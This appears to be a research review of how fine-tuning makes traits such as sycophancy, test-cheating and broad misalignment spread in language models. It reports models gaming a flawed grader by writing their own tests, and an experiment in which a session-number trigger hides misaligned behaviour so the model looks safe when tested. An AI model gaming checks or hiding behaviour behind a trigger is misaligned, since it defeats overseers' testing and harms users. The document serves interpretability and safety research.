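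The experiments used Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and covered four behaviours: mentioning goblins (a habit taken from ChatGPT), shortening mathematical reasoning, agreeing with a user's wrong sums, and writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. Each behaviour was trained under 15 system prompts, including "You are a helpful assistant", several characters such as a merchant and an angel, and a string of gibberish. Training a separate LoRA for each combination of model, behaviour and prompt gave 120 fine-tuned models.

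For each model they calculated the narrowness of the trained behaviour:

$$\Delta(s) = B(s; s) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s' \in S} B(s'; s)$$

Here $B(s'; s)$ is how often a model trained under prompt $s$ shows the behaviour under prompt $s'$, and $S$ contains the other test prompts, except those that ask for the behaviour. Qwen trained to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned them in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others, a narrowness of 16.6 points. In an experiment with three other training prompts, the rates averaged 63.8% under the training prompt and 0.4% under others.

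Zhao and colleagues also measured how far each prompt was from the default before any fine-tuning. They placed the prompt before 10,000 passages of web text, averaged the activations at the last token, and compared the result with the average for the model's default prompt:

$$d(s) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L}\left[1 - \cos\big(\mu_\ell(s),\, \mu_\ell(\text{default})\big)\right]$$

$\mu_\ell$ is the average activation at layer $\ell$, and $L$ is a band of middle layers. The behaviour later spread more widely when the prompt was closer to the default. Distance correlated with narrowness at 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama, averaged over the four behaviours.

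A correlation of 0.72 leaves about half the variation between prompts unexplained, and Zhao and colleagues treat distance only as a guide to which prompts will confine a behaviour more than others. The distance also may not measure a persona, since even the gibberish prompt, which describes nobody, has a distance from the default. And for three of the behaviours, one of the 15 training prompts explicitly asked for the behaviour. Such a prompt might keep the behaviour narrow because any obedient assistant would have complied, so complying is little evidence about the model's character.

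### The system prompt and the assistant header

Zhao and colleagues then used reverse patching on the models trained to mention goblins or cheat on tests. They patched either the system prompt together with the header of the user's turn, or the assistant header, the few tokens that open the model's reply in every conversation.

Broad traits depended more on the assistant header, while narrow traits depended more on the system prompt. In the goblin model trained under "You are a helpful assistant", patching the header substantially reduced the habit. In goblin models with a narrow habit, patching the header did little, but patching the system prompt worked well. The cheating models mostly depended on the header, though the system prompt mattered more as the trait became narrower.

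Patching worked only in the middle of the network. In the Qwen models trained to cheat, patches at layers 0 to 8 or 20 to 35 left the behaviour intact, and patches at roughly layers 11 to 19 reduced it. (The company marker that failed to change refusals was at layer 3, although in a different model.)

This pattern could appear even if every layer contributed equally to the trait. Suppose fine-tuning makes each layer add the same small amount to a trait signal at the assistant header, and attention copies that signal to the answer tokens around layer 18. A patch at layer 5 removes only what has accumulated so far, and later layers rebuild much of the signal. A patch at layer 30 comes too late, because attention has already copied the signal to the answer tokens. Only patches in between have much effect.

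A peak in the middle layers also doesn't show that the trait is a high-level concept. The goblin habit is a very superficial trained behaviour, yet it depended on the middle layers too. A bias that acted only on the final choice of words should have depended on late layers.

A result from *BLOCK-EM* (2026), by Ustaomeroglu and Qu, doesn't fit the middle-layer pattern. The paper studied a model that became misaligned despite a training penalty designed to prevent it. According to Loos and Eberle, whose own experiments come next, restoring the original activations at the prompt tokens reduced the misalignment most at earlier layers. The penalty acted at layer 20, so it may have made the trait take an unusual route through the network.

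### Moving a trait through the prompt

Reverse patching tests whether a trait depends on certain activations. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) also tested whether a fine-tuned model's processing of the prompt is enough to produce the trait in the original model.

For each token a model processes, each attention layer stores two vectors, a key and a value. The key helps determine how much weight later tokens give that token, and the value supplies the information they take from it. In a standard transformer, earlier tokens can affect later ones only through these stored vectors. Loos and Eberle had a fine-tuned model process the prompt, then had the original model write the answer using the fine-tuned model's keys and values. They also had the fine-tuned model write the answer using the original model's keys and values. They tested 12 behaviours in three models with up to 8 billion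 parameters.

| Trained behaviour | Original model using the fine-tuned model's keys and values | Fine-tuned model using the original's keys and values |
|---|---|---|
| Conventions, such as always answering in German | Mostly shows it | Mostly loses it |
| Dispositions, such as misalignment and sycophancy | Shows it to a substantial degree | Mostly loses it |
| Capabilities, such as extracting records from text | Mostly cannot do it | Mostly keeps it |

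Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time after training on bad medical advice. The original model never did, but its rate rose to 4.8% when it used the fine-tuned model's keys and values for both the prompt and the answer it was generating. Because this method replaces the keys and values at every layer, it can remove effects that survive patching a single layer.

A few token positions, mainly in the system prompt and the chat template, accounted for most of the change in the models' predictions. The last token of the prompt mattered especially for dispositions. These tokens were the same in every training example, and Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning stores behaviour at positions that are always present. That would help explain Zhao and colleagues' finding that broad traits depended on the assistant header, which is also present in every later conversation.

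Training a model to answer only in German teaches it a convention rather than a new character, yet this trait is carried by the prompt tokens in much the same way as misalignment. Finding a trait at those tokens therefore does little to show whether it is a bias on the output or a concept of the speaker.

Heavier training also seems to make some traits depend less on the keys and values computed for the prompt. After LoRA training at a low learning rate, Qwen2.5-7B stopped answering in German when its keys and values for the prompt were replaced with the original model's. At ten times that learning rate, it still answered in German 64% of the time, and at twenty times, 86%. Full fine-tuning behaved like LoRA at roughly eight times the learning rate. In full fine-tunes of Qwen and Llama, sycophancy survived the swap in 45% to 80% of answers, compared with 9% to 24% for LoRA, but misalignment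 still nearly vanished.

### Moving a prompt towards the default

The correlation between distance and narrowness could have many causes, so Zhao and colleagues tried to change the distance. They trained a model on one behaviour with no added system prompt, then trained it further under a different prompt. For models taught the same behaviour in both rounds, the table shows how often that behaviour appeared under prompts other than the one used in the second round.

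| Behaviour | Default prompt only | Different prompt only | Default prompt, then a different one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning goblins | 46.4% | 0.4% | 68.0% |
| Sycophancy | 52.3% | 46.1% | 70.8% |
| Cheating on tests | 64.5% | 27.0% | 71.0% |

Some of the spread in the last column is unsurprising, because the model had already learned the behaviour under the default prompt. But training only under a different prompt left goblin mentions elsewhere at 0.4%, while the same training after the default training raised them by more than 21 points. Goblin training under the default prompt also made sycophancy spread further when the model later learned it under another prompt, and narrowness fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points. This is better evidence that the earlier training had changed something shared, because goblins have no obvious connection with agreeing about sums.

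Zhao and colleagues also changed the distance directly, by training the model to respond to 8,000 web passages under a "playful mentor" prompt as it normally would under the default prompt. This cut the distance between the two prompts by 94%. When they later trained cheating under the mentor prompt, the narrowness of cheating was −0.1 points instead of 18.5, and for sycophancy it was 5.6 instead of 26.0. For goblins, narrowness fell only from 61.9 to 51.3. The mentor prompt still confined most of the goblin habit even though it was almost indistinguishable from the default by this measure, so distance can't be the only factor.

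A control makes the smaller differences harder to interpret. When the model was taught to answer as an amnesiac under a prompt that described an echo, the mentor prompt's distance stayed almost unchanged, but narrowness under the mentor prompt fell to 16.9 for sycophancy and rose to 26.0 for cheating.

### Holding the default persona still

If a trait spreads because training changes the default persona, preventing that change should confine it. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty, which they call persona-preserving regularization, to the ordinary training loss:

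$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(f_0(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\,\big\Vert\, f_\theta(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_0$ is the original model, $f_\theta$ is the model in training, $s_0$ is the default prompt and $x$ is a user's question. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of $f_\theta$ have moved from those of $f_0$. The penalty applies only under the default prompt, so the model can still change under the training prompt.

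When Qwen learned to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", the penalty reduced mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose from 56.0% to 61.0%. The other prompts included characters the penalty had never been applied to, such as a noir detective, so its effect on them supports the idea of a shared default. But the model may instead have learned to mention goblins only when it recognised the training prompt.

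The method's most striking result came from reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed grader, which gave full marks if the model wrote its own test function and it ran without an error. They used a version of the penalty that discourages answers the original model would hardly ever give.

| Training | Correct solutions, training prompt | Cheating, training prompt | Cheating, default prompt | Cheating, prompt forbidding it |
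|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45.4% | 49.8% | 41.8% | 53.6% |
| With a standard penalty on all change | 40.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With the default-persona penalty | 44.2% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |

Across the four prompts tested, the model cheated in 42% to 55% of answers after ordinary training, and in at most 0.2% with the default-persona penalty. The standard penalty also stopped the cheating, but the model learned less. Accuracy is averaged over three training runs that varied by several points, so the difference in learning is less certain than the difference in cheating.

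Surprisingly, cheating disappeared even under the training prompt, where the goblin habit had survived. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the goblin examples taught the habit directly, whereas in reinforcement learning the model first has to find the exploit by chance. If the penalty makes the exploit rarer everywhere, training has fewer chances to reward it.

### Training three layers at a time

Patching shows which activations a model uses once training is over. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues instead restricted which layers training could change. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice or sycophancy in one subject, updating either the whole model or only three consecutive layers, and then tested the models on other subjects. The results roughly followed a line:

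$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

$p_{\text{trained}}$ and $p_{\text{other}}$ are how often the trait appears in the trained subject and in another subject. $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The slope $\beta$ measures how strongly the trait spreads as the model learns it better.

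When training updated every layer, models of different sizes and families mostly fell close to the same line for each pair of subjects. In Qwen2.5-14B, varying the LoRA rank or the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) changed the slope by at most 0.13. A lower learning rate reduced the spread of a trait mainly because the model learned the trait less well.

Restricting which layers were trained had a larger effect. For unsafe advice spreading from medicine to home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when training updated only the three earliest layers and 0.37 when it updated only the last three. In an invented example, 20% of repair advice is unsafe when half the medical answers are unsafe. When 90% of the medical answers are unsafe, the repair figure rises to 49% with a slope of 0.63 and to 36% with a slope of 0.37. Training the last layers gave a lower slope than training the earliest in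 48 of 50 comparisons.

This depth pattern seems to support the expectation that late layers hold shallower habits, but it may be a general property of fine-tuning. A change in the first layers affects everything that follows, including any middle-layer representation of the speaker, while a change in the last three layers can only use what earlier layers have computed. However, sycophancy spread almost fully to new subjects whichever layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained. The depth pattern also reappeared when they trained Qwen on reading-comprehension questions, which have no persona to spread.

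They also steered Qwen2.5-14B one layer at a time with a direction for unsafe advice. Steering the middle layers produced the most unsafe answers, but the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. The best layer for steering a trait may therefore differ from the layer where training makes the trait spread furthest.

They also measured a trait milder than malice. Their grader classed 25.4% of a large sample of medical and home-repair answers as unsafe, but only 4.3% met Betley and colleagues' criteria for emergent misalignment. The difference between early and late layers still held under both measures.

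### Prompted characters and trained ones

Researchers have traced prompted personas through the network in more detail than trained ones. *Tracing the Persona Circuit* (Qin, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages in which the model gathers clues about the character, combines them into a stable intention, and turns that intention into words. When the model drifts back into a generic assistant, the character's signal is often still present but too weak to override the default. Strengthening that signal during generation kept characters more consistent in long conversations.

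*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) gives a compatible account based on activation patching, in which early MLP layers turn the words that describe a persona into a richer representation, and middle attention layers use it to shape the answer. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues report in *Steering at the Source* (2026) that just three attention heads govern persona and style. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head gathers information from other tokens.

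A fine-tuned model's prompt may not describe a character, which leaves the model no such clues to gather. Perhaps training writes the equivalent of those clues into the template tokens, and the later stages then work as usual. Danilov and colleagues found that roleplay features can at least become active without a request for roleplay. In Gemma-3-4B, features for immersive roleplay sometimes became active in the default assistant when a user expressed strong emotion, and the model then gave bizarre, theatrical replies.

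Haseeb and Tahir adapted the tracing method of Qin and colleagues to trained traits. They used three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, one trained on bad medical advice, one on bad financial advice and one on bad sports advice. They inserted the output of each copy's attention heads into the original model, one head at a time, and measured how far this moved the activations at layer 23 towards a misalignment direction. Of 368 heads, three ranked in the top five for every copy, one at layer 18 and two at layer 21. They then restored each copy's own top five heads to the original model's outputs while the copy wrote its answers.

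| Training data | Misaligned answers | With five chosen heads restored | With random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random heads came from the same layers, so the choice of heads mattered. But the test used only nine prompts, and a head's output can reflect changes to earlier layers as well as to the head itself. All three models were trained on bad advice. Li and colleagues found that misalignment directions differed greatly between advice and code, so a model trained on insecure code might use other heads.

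### A general character behind a narrow cue

Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows that a trait can depend on a trigger and still affect answers on many subjects. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, with a fixed trigger in the system prompt, such as "The session number is 849172." They then asked the model general questions unrelated to finance.

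After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave misaligned answers 57.1% of the time with the session number and 48.8% under other prompts. Adding the default-persona penalty to the loss, with the same data and training method, changed these rates to 68.8% and 3.3%, so the trait now appeared mostly with the session number. In both cases the misbehaviour spread well beyond finance, so the session number seems to control when the model becomes a bad adviser but not what kind. In the mixture-of-speakers formula, the session number changes $p(z \mid x)$, the weight on each speaker.

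This evidence favours a high-level concept for misalignment, but not for every trained trait, since goblins and German answers can depend on the same token positions. The causal evidence comes from small models, mostly with 3 to 14 billion parameters and mostly trained with LoRA. Much of the patching replaced activations one layer at a time, which can understate a trait that the model rebuilds in later layers or carries by several routes. Despite these limits, the trigger experiment raises a concern for anyone testing a model, because the model trained with the penalty would appear almost completely safe without the session number.

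## What fine-tuning writes into the weights

With the session-number trigger, Zhao and colleagues produced two different traits from the same financial advice by changing the training loss. The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning may matter as much. LoRA's low rank limits how complex the change to the weights can be, so a model could learn the same examples differently under the two methods.

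### The same code, two methods

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-32B on the 6,000 insecure code completions that Betley and colleagues had used. They trained some copies with a rank-32 LoRA and others with full fine-tuning, keeping the examples, prompt format and number of training steps the same. They then asked every copy each of Betley's eight general questions 100 times and had another model judge the answers. An answer counted as misaligned only if it was also coherent.

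Over four training runs of the chat model, 3.4% of answers (109 of 3,200) were misaligned after LoRA and 0.3% (11 of 3,200) after full fine-tuning. For copies trained on secure code, the rates were about 0.1% and 0.2%. The base model's rate was also higher after LoRA, at 1.8% compared with 0.1% after full fine-tuning.

Part of this gap comes from the format of the answers. Full fine-tuning made the model answer everyday questions with code, which leaves little room to express malice. In one run, 702 of 800 answers were code and only 87 were coherent prose. At a lower learning rate, the one used for LoRA, full fine-tuning produced 429 coherent prose answers, of which seven (1.6%) were misaligned, compared with 6.1% in the corresponding LoRA run. The gap is therefore closer to fourfold than tenfold when only prose is counted. Full fine-tuning may also have caused a little broad misalignment,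 since its secure-code control gave one misaligned answer, compared with these seven.

The software doesn't explain the rest. When Drake and Eberstadt ran LoRA in the same training program and at the same learning rate as full fine-tuning, it still produced 3.5% misaligned answers. The comparison is more trustworthy than the absolute rates because the same judge scored both methods. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that measured misalignment can change substantially with the judge or threshold, even when the answers are identical.

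### Measuring the change

Drake and Eberstadt also looked for a persona direction, $\hat P$, in the change itself. They computed the direction from misaligned and aligned answers, as Soligo and colleagues had, and scaled it to length one. Then they ran a fixed set of texts through the model before and after fine-tuning. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two average activations, which they call the drift, its alignment with the persona direction is

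$$\cos(\Delta, \hat P) = \frac{\Delta \cdot \hat P}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

The cosine fell from +0.17 for a rank-1 LoRA to +0.11 at rank 32, +0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 after full fine-tuning. On this measure, LoRA moved the model towards the persona, while full fine-tuning moved it away.

These are small parts of the total change. The persona direction accounts for about 3% of the drift's squared length (0.17 squared). A much larger share, between 56% and 64%, lay along the direction from the chat model back to the base model. This is unsurprising because the training used a plain prompt format without the usual chat markers. Training on secure code moved the model about as far back toward the base model as training on insecure code did. So did full fine-tuning, which rarely produced misaligned answers. Losing the effects of chat training is therefore not enough to explain the misalignment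 in these models.

The second measure, weight-update enrichment, looks at the weights directly. For a matrix that writes into the residual stream, let $\Delta W$ be the change that fine-tuning made and $d$ the number of dimensions in the stream:

$$E = \frac{\lVert \hat P^{\top} \Delta W \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F^2 / d}$$

The numerator measures how much of the weight change writes along the persona direction. The denominator is the average amount for a random direction, where $\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared changes to all the weights in the matrix. A value of 1 therefore means that the change writes along the persona direction no more than expected by chance.

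| Chat model trained with | Insecure code | Secure code |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 32 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Since $d$ is 5,120, even an enrichment of 3.7 means that less than 0.1% of the squared change writes along the persona direction. The rows are also hard to compare, because a change spread over thousands of directions will almost always score close to 1, while a low-rank change can land further from 1 by chance. The secure-code LoRA is a fairer comparison for the insecure-code one, and it scored about half as much.

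Both measures depend on where the persona direction came from. Drake and Eberstadt estimated it from the answers of misaligned LoRA models and first measured the drift on those same answers. They then repeated the measurement on an independent set of 200 answers that the original chat model had given to other questions. On this set, every fine-tuned chat model moved away from the persona, with shifts of −0.03 at rank 1, −0.08 at rank 64 and −0.21 after full fine-tuning. The order was the same as in the first measurement, but the shifts from LoRA and full fine-tuning no longer had opposite signs.

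They also built a second persona direction without using a misaligned fine-tune, by comparing the original chat model's activations when it was told to be evil with those when it was told to be ethical. LoRA's weight changes were not concentrated along this direction, contrary to their prediction, and every model scored between 1.0 and 1.5. Both directions could cause misaligned answers when transplanted into other models, so neither is just an artefact. But the enrichment of 3.7 may partly reflect a peculiarity of LoRA training on insecure code, and it is weak evidence that training strengthened a persona the model already had.

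### The rank ladder

If LoRA's limited freedom causes the broad misalignment, a higher rank should reduce it. In single runs on insecure code, it did.

| Update | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.1% | 1.2% |

Both rank and the amount learned change down this table, because a higher-rank adapter learns more of the task in the same number of steps. Drake and Eberstadt therefore retrained ranks 1 and 64 at other learning rates. At about a third of the original rate, the rank-1 adapter learned nothing and gave no misaligned answers, while the rank-64 adapter gave 5.1% misaligned answers, the same as rank 32 in the table. At three times the original rate, rank 1 gave 3.8% and rank 64 gave 0.6%. They now interpret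 the trend across ranks as a combined effect of rank and learning rate.

Full fine-tuning differs from LoRA in more than how far training has progressed. In the main runs, it ended with a training loss of 0.20 to 0.22, compared with 0.16 to 0.17 for LoRA trained through the same program, so it had fitted the examples less well. A gentler full fine-tune brought the loss down to 0.16, and still only 0.75% of answers were misaligned.

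The pattern across the ladder may also be specific to this dataset and model. Zhang and colleagues mostly found the opposite in their LoRA runs, with broad misalignment increasing as training loss fell. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B gave at most about 2% misaligned answers at every rank in the ladder, with no peak at rank 1. Gemma-2-27B learned to write about twice as much insecure code as its control, but only 1.7% of its answers were misaligned, against 0.5% for the control.

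The same data and method didn't always produce the same trait. Five rank-32 runs on the chat model differed only in their random seed, but in one of them misalignment was 0.12%, the same rate as in its secure-code control. That run's activations had still moved further along the persona direction than the control's, so training may have left a weaker version of the trait that rarely affected the answers.

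### Why a small update might borrow a persona

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank update has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill. Instead, it strengthens an existing persona that would write insecure code and do other bad things. A less constrained update can learn the narrow skill directly, which makes the persona unnecessary.

An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose the training data contains two kinds of security hole, and fitting it requires raising the model's score for each by 1. Strengthening a malicious persona by an amount $s$ raises the first score by $s$ and the second by $s/2$, while a narrow adjustment raises only one score. If the update can make only one adjustment, a narrow one can fix one score but leaves the other off by 1, for a total squared error of 1. Strengthening the persona by 1.2 fits neither score exactly, but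 it misses by only 0.2 and 0.4, for a smaller total squared error of 0.2.

If two adjustments are allowed, two narrow ones fit the data perfectly. Strengthening the persona by 1 and adding a narrow adjustment of 0.5 for the second hole also fits perfectly, and this solution is smaller, with a squared size of 1.25 instead of 2. The extra freedom makes the narrow solution possible but doesn't explain why training would produce it.

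Soligo, Turner and colleagues give a reason to expect the opposite in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026). As Drake and Eberstadt summarise that work, broad misalignment has lower loss and is more stable than narrow misalignment. One likely reason is that a model trained to give bad medical advice must, to stay narrow, learn both how to give bad advice and when a question is medical. Every training question is medical, so learning to recognise medical questions never improves the training loss. Any part of the update used for that is unavailable for fitting the advice.

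Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by training Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. No schedule produced clearly better behaviour at an equal or lower loss. However, they used only LoRA. The gentler full fine-tune on insecure code shows that a narrower solution can exist at about the same loss as LoRA, at least for that dataset.

Drake and Eberstadt tested the shortcut more directly by measuring whether the persona helps the model predict its training data. They steered the original chat model towards the persona and measured how fast the loss on insecure code changed. The loss fell with a slope of −0.52, compared with about zero for a random direction. After full fine-tuning on insecure code, the slope was −0.004, so the persona no longer helped, as it should if the shortcut explanation is right.

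But the original slope was −0.37 on secure code, so about 70% of the persona's apparent usefulness had nothing to do with the security holes. Nadaf found a similar pattern in the first training step on Qwen2.5-14B. A step on insecure code moved the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than a step on the same code with an educational framing, but a step on harmless chat pointed more strongly that way than either. In Nadaf's finished models, the educational code produced somewhat more misalignment than the insecure code (4.5% to 8.0%, against 1.8% to 5.2%), the reverse of Betley and colleagues' result. The specifically harmful features of the data seem to account for only a small part of the shift towards misalignment.

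It is also unclear whether the less constrained updates taught the model the narrow task any better. Among coherent code answers, the insecure share was 10.3% at rank 1 and 10.2% at rank 64. During full fine-tuning, Drake and Eberstadt's measure of insecure code ended at 10.8%, compared with 9.7% for the secure-code control. The model's tendency to answer in code increased much more clearly than its tendency to make that code insecure.

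Two tests ruled out other explanations. Misalignment never exceeded 0.75% at any of eight checkpoints, including one after 11 steps when most answers were still prose, so full fine-tuning did not acquire the broad trait early and then suppress it. Overly large updates were not the cause either, because restraining them did not bring the trait back. With a penalty on the size of the weight change, misalignment reached at most 1.1%, even when the penalty was strong enough to eliminate the insecure coding.

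Finding where fine-tuning writes a trait into the weights is harder than finding a direction that expresses it. When Nadaf removed the persona directions from the weight gradient during training on bad advice, misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the intervention. Training evidently didn't need that part of the gradient to produce the trait, perhaps because changes elsewhere in the weights can still move the activations along those directions.

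### Bad medical advice spreads either way

If freedom to change the weights always led to a narrow solution, full fine-tuning should confine bad medical advice as well. It doesn't.

| Training data | LoRA, rank 32 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.8% | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice | 0.3% | 1.0% |

These results come from single runs of the chat model. Drake and Eberstadt argue that the outcome depends on how close the training task is to broad misalignment and how constrained the update is. Writing insecure code is very different from answering questions where a model could express malice, so a limited update learns it through the persona, while a freer update can learn it directly. Bad medical advice is so similar to other bad advice that learning to give it at all changes the model's answers elsewhere.

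How openly harmful the data looks can't explain the difference. Drake and Eberstadt rated the training answers for explicit harm and compared the ratings with the results of full fine-tuning. The last column shows how much steering along the persona direction affected the training loss in the finished model.

| Training data | Explicit harm | Misaligned answers | Size of loss slope |
|---|---|---|---|
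| Insecure code | 38 | 0.1% | 0.004 |
| Bad medical advice | 48 | 21.7% | 0.150 |
| Risky financial advice | 53 | 13.9% | 0.130 |
| Extreme sports advice | 66 | 6.4% | 0.106 |

The loss slope ranks the four datasets correctly, but a random ordering of four would be correct one time in 24. The slope is also measured on models that have already been trained, so it helps describe what happened but can't predict it before training.

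Distance is still mostly a proposed explanation. Drake and Eberstadt's direct measure of it barely distinguishes medical advice from code. Li and colleagues offer some independent support. They compared activations before fine-tuning and found that the three advice datasets lay close together, with insecure code much farther away. Open-ended questions, which most tests of emergent misalignment use, tended to lie close to the advice datasets. But advice and code also differ in format and length. Such differences can matter, since *An Emergent Mirage* traced an apparently rapid recovery from misalignment largely to the length of the training responses.

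The explanation has made one successful prediction, that training on bad medical advice would also cause broad misalignment under LoRA. It is harder to reconcile with GPT-4o, which became misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code at OpenAI. OpenAI's researchers did not report whether that fine-tuning updated all the weights, but if it did, the explanation implies that the misalignment should have stayed narrow. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that code may lie closer to broad misalignment in GPT-4o. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure that distance, and the explanation is difficult to refute if its proponents can assume a different distance for each model.

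The medical trait also has a different form in the weights. Drake and Eberstadt kept only the largest components of the full fine-tuning update. Misalignment rose gradually as they kept more, and approached its full rate only when they kept many. So full fine-tuning had spread the trait over many directions, although training a rank-1 adapter on the same kind of medical advice can also produce broad misalignment. Steering the model away from the persona during training on this advice made the trait stronger, which would be surprising if the persona were a shortcut the model could do without.

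The traits from the two datasets overlap only in part. Raw cosine similarities can exaggerate agreement because activations vary a great deal along some directions in all text, so Drake and Eberstadt rescaled the activations to even out this variation. After rescaling, the persona directions from insecure code and bad medical advice had a similarity of 0.27. The other pairs among the four datasets had similarities between 0.03 and 0.12, with financial and sports advice falling from 0.57 to 0.04. By comparison, insecure-code models trained from different random seeds had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84. These results make a single stored "bad persona" less plausible than the similarities above 0.8 that Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 suggest.

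### Finding a persona by deleting weights

A different approach starts with the original model and asks which of its weights a persona needs. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, did this by pruning, which means setting some weights to zero. They ran text written in a persona through the model and scored each weight $w_{ij}$, which connects input $j$ to output $i$:

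$$S_{ij} = |w_{ij}| \cdot A_j$$

$A_j$ is the average size of input $j$ on the persona's text. A weight scores highly if it is large and its input is active when the model reads that text. For each output, the method keeps the highest-scoring weights, typically 40%, and zeroes the rest. The kept weights form a subnetwork, and the list of them is its mask. The method involves no training, so one model can switch persona by switching masks.

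Most of the tests used the 16 Myers-Briggs types, which combine four either-or traits such as introversion or extraversion. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a validated psychological test. With 60% of its weights removed, Llama-2-13B showed the intended type 75% of the time under the better of two scoring methods and 44% under the other. In a separate test, Llama-3-8B matched a power-seeking persona on 45.5% of questions when prompted, 60.5% with the best mask and 69.5% after fine-tuning. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

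These results suggest that the original weights are enough to produce some persona-like behaviour, as the persona selection model would predict. They don't show that each persona has its own place in the weights. The masks for introverted and extraverted types differed in only 1.34% of their entries. Since each mask keeps 40% of the weights, about 98% of the weights in one subnetwork are also in the other. Ye and colleagues also devised a contrastive method that separates opposing personas more strongly, but that separation is partly a product of the method, which assigns disputed weights to one persona or the other.

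Pruning can also reveal a behaviour by removing weights that suppress it. Suppose one weight adds 2 to the score of a flattering answer and another subtracts 2. The full model shows no flattery, but flattery appears when a mask removes the second weight. The remaining weight contributes to flattery, but the full model's behaviour depends on both. A comparison with masks built from unrelated text that remove the same share of weights would help show how much of the effect is specific to the persona.

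To find which parts of a subnetwork matter, Ye and colleagues restored one layer component at a time. Llama-3-8B normally tested as ENFJ (extraverted, intuitive, feeling, judging), and a mask made it INFP (introverted, intuitive, feeling, perceiving). Restoring an attention component in the first layer changed little. Restoring an MLP component in an early layer changed the balance of perceiving to judging answers from 15–4 to 6–13, and of thinking to feeling answers from 3–17 to 9–11. Both changes were towards the original model, which preferred feeling only weakly. The INFP persona therefore depended on the deletion in that MLP component. But the model still tested as introverted, so restoring one component didn't fully bring back the original persona. Ye and colleagues conclude that the persona is spread across several MLP components.

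None of these masks came from a fine-tuned persona. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing which weights fine-tuning uses. They collected answers from a model fine-tuned on narrow bad data and estimated how much each weight in the original model contributed to producing them. The estimate multiplies the weight by the gradient of the loss, which approximates how the loss would change if the weight were zero. They then deleted a sparse set of the weights that contributed most to the bad answers from the original model, keeping those important for harmless tasks, before fine-tuning it on the bad data.

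The pruned models still learned the narrow behaviour but showed less broad misalignment. In most cases, pruning weights chosen using one dataset also reduced misalignment after training on another. This is better evidence of a shared cause than similar directions are, because the weights were deleted before training and deleting them changed what the training produced. Orgad and colleagues say this shows the weights are necessary, not that they contain the whole mechanism. A model with only those weights couldn't produce language at all.

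## Steering traits while the model runs

Steering changes a model's activations but not its weights, so unlike deleting weights, it isn't permanent. A researcher can strengthen or weaken a trait, then get the original model back by stopping. Researchers can also use steering to test whether a direction in the activations affects behaviour at all.

The result of steering depends on which examples define the direction, which layer it is added to and how strongly. A poor choice of any of these can make a useful direction seem to have no effect, which is one possible reason steering at layer 3 didn't explain the company models' refusals.

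### From contrasting examples to a steering vector

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) describes a full steering procedure and applies it to seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The procedure starts with pairs of opposed answers to the same question. Raj split the 1,500 sycophancy pairs into 900 for building the vector, 300 for choosing the settings and 300 for a final test. At every layer, Raj recorded the residual stream at the token carrying each answer, subtracted one recording from the other within each pair, and averaged the differences.

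Researchers can also get the contrast from instructions. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) gave 50 moral dilemmas to Qwen2.5-7B, with five prefixes that encouraged altruism and five that encouraged self-interest. They kept only the pairs of answers in which another model rated the altruistic answer at 50 or more out of 100 and the self-interested one below 50.

This version needs a model that will produce examples of the trait. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) had nothing to average because gpt-oss-20b refused to write any evil examples. They took a vector from a fine-tuned variant instead, and it worked in the original model. Failing to extract a direction is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't have one.

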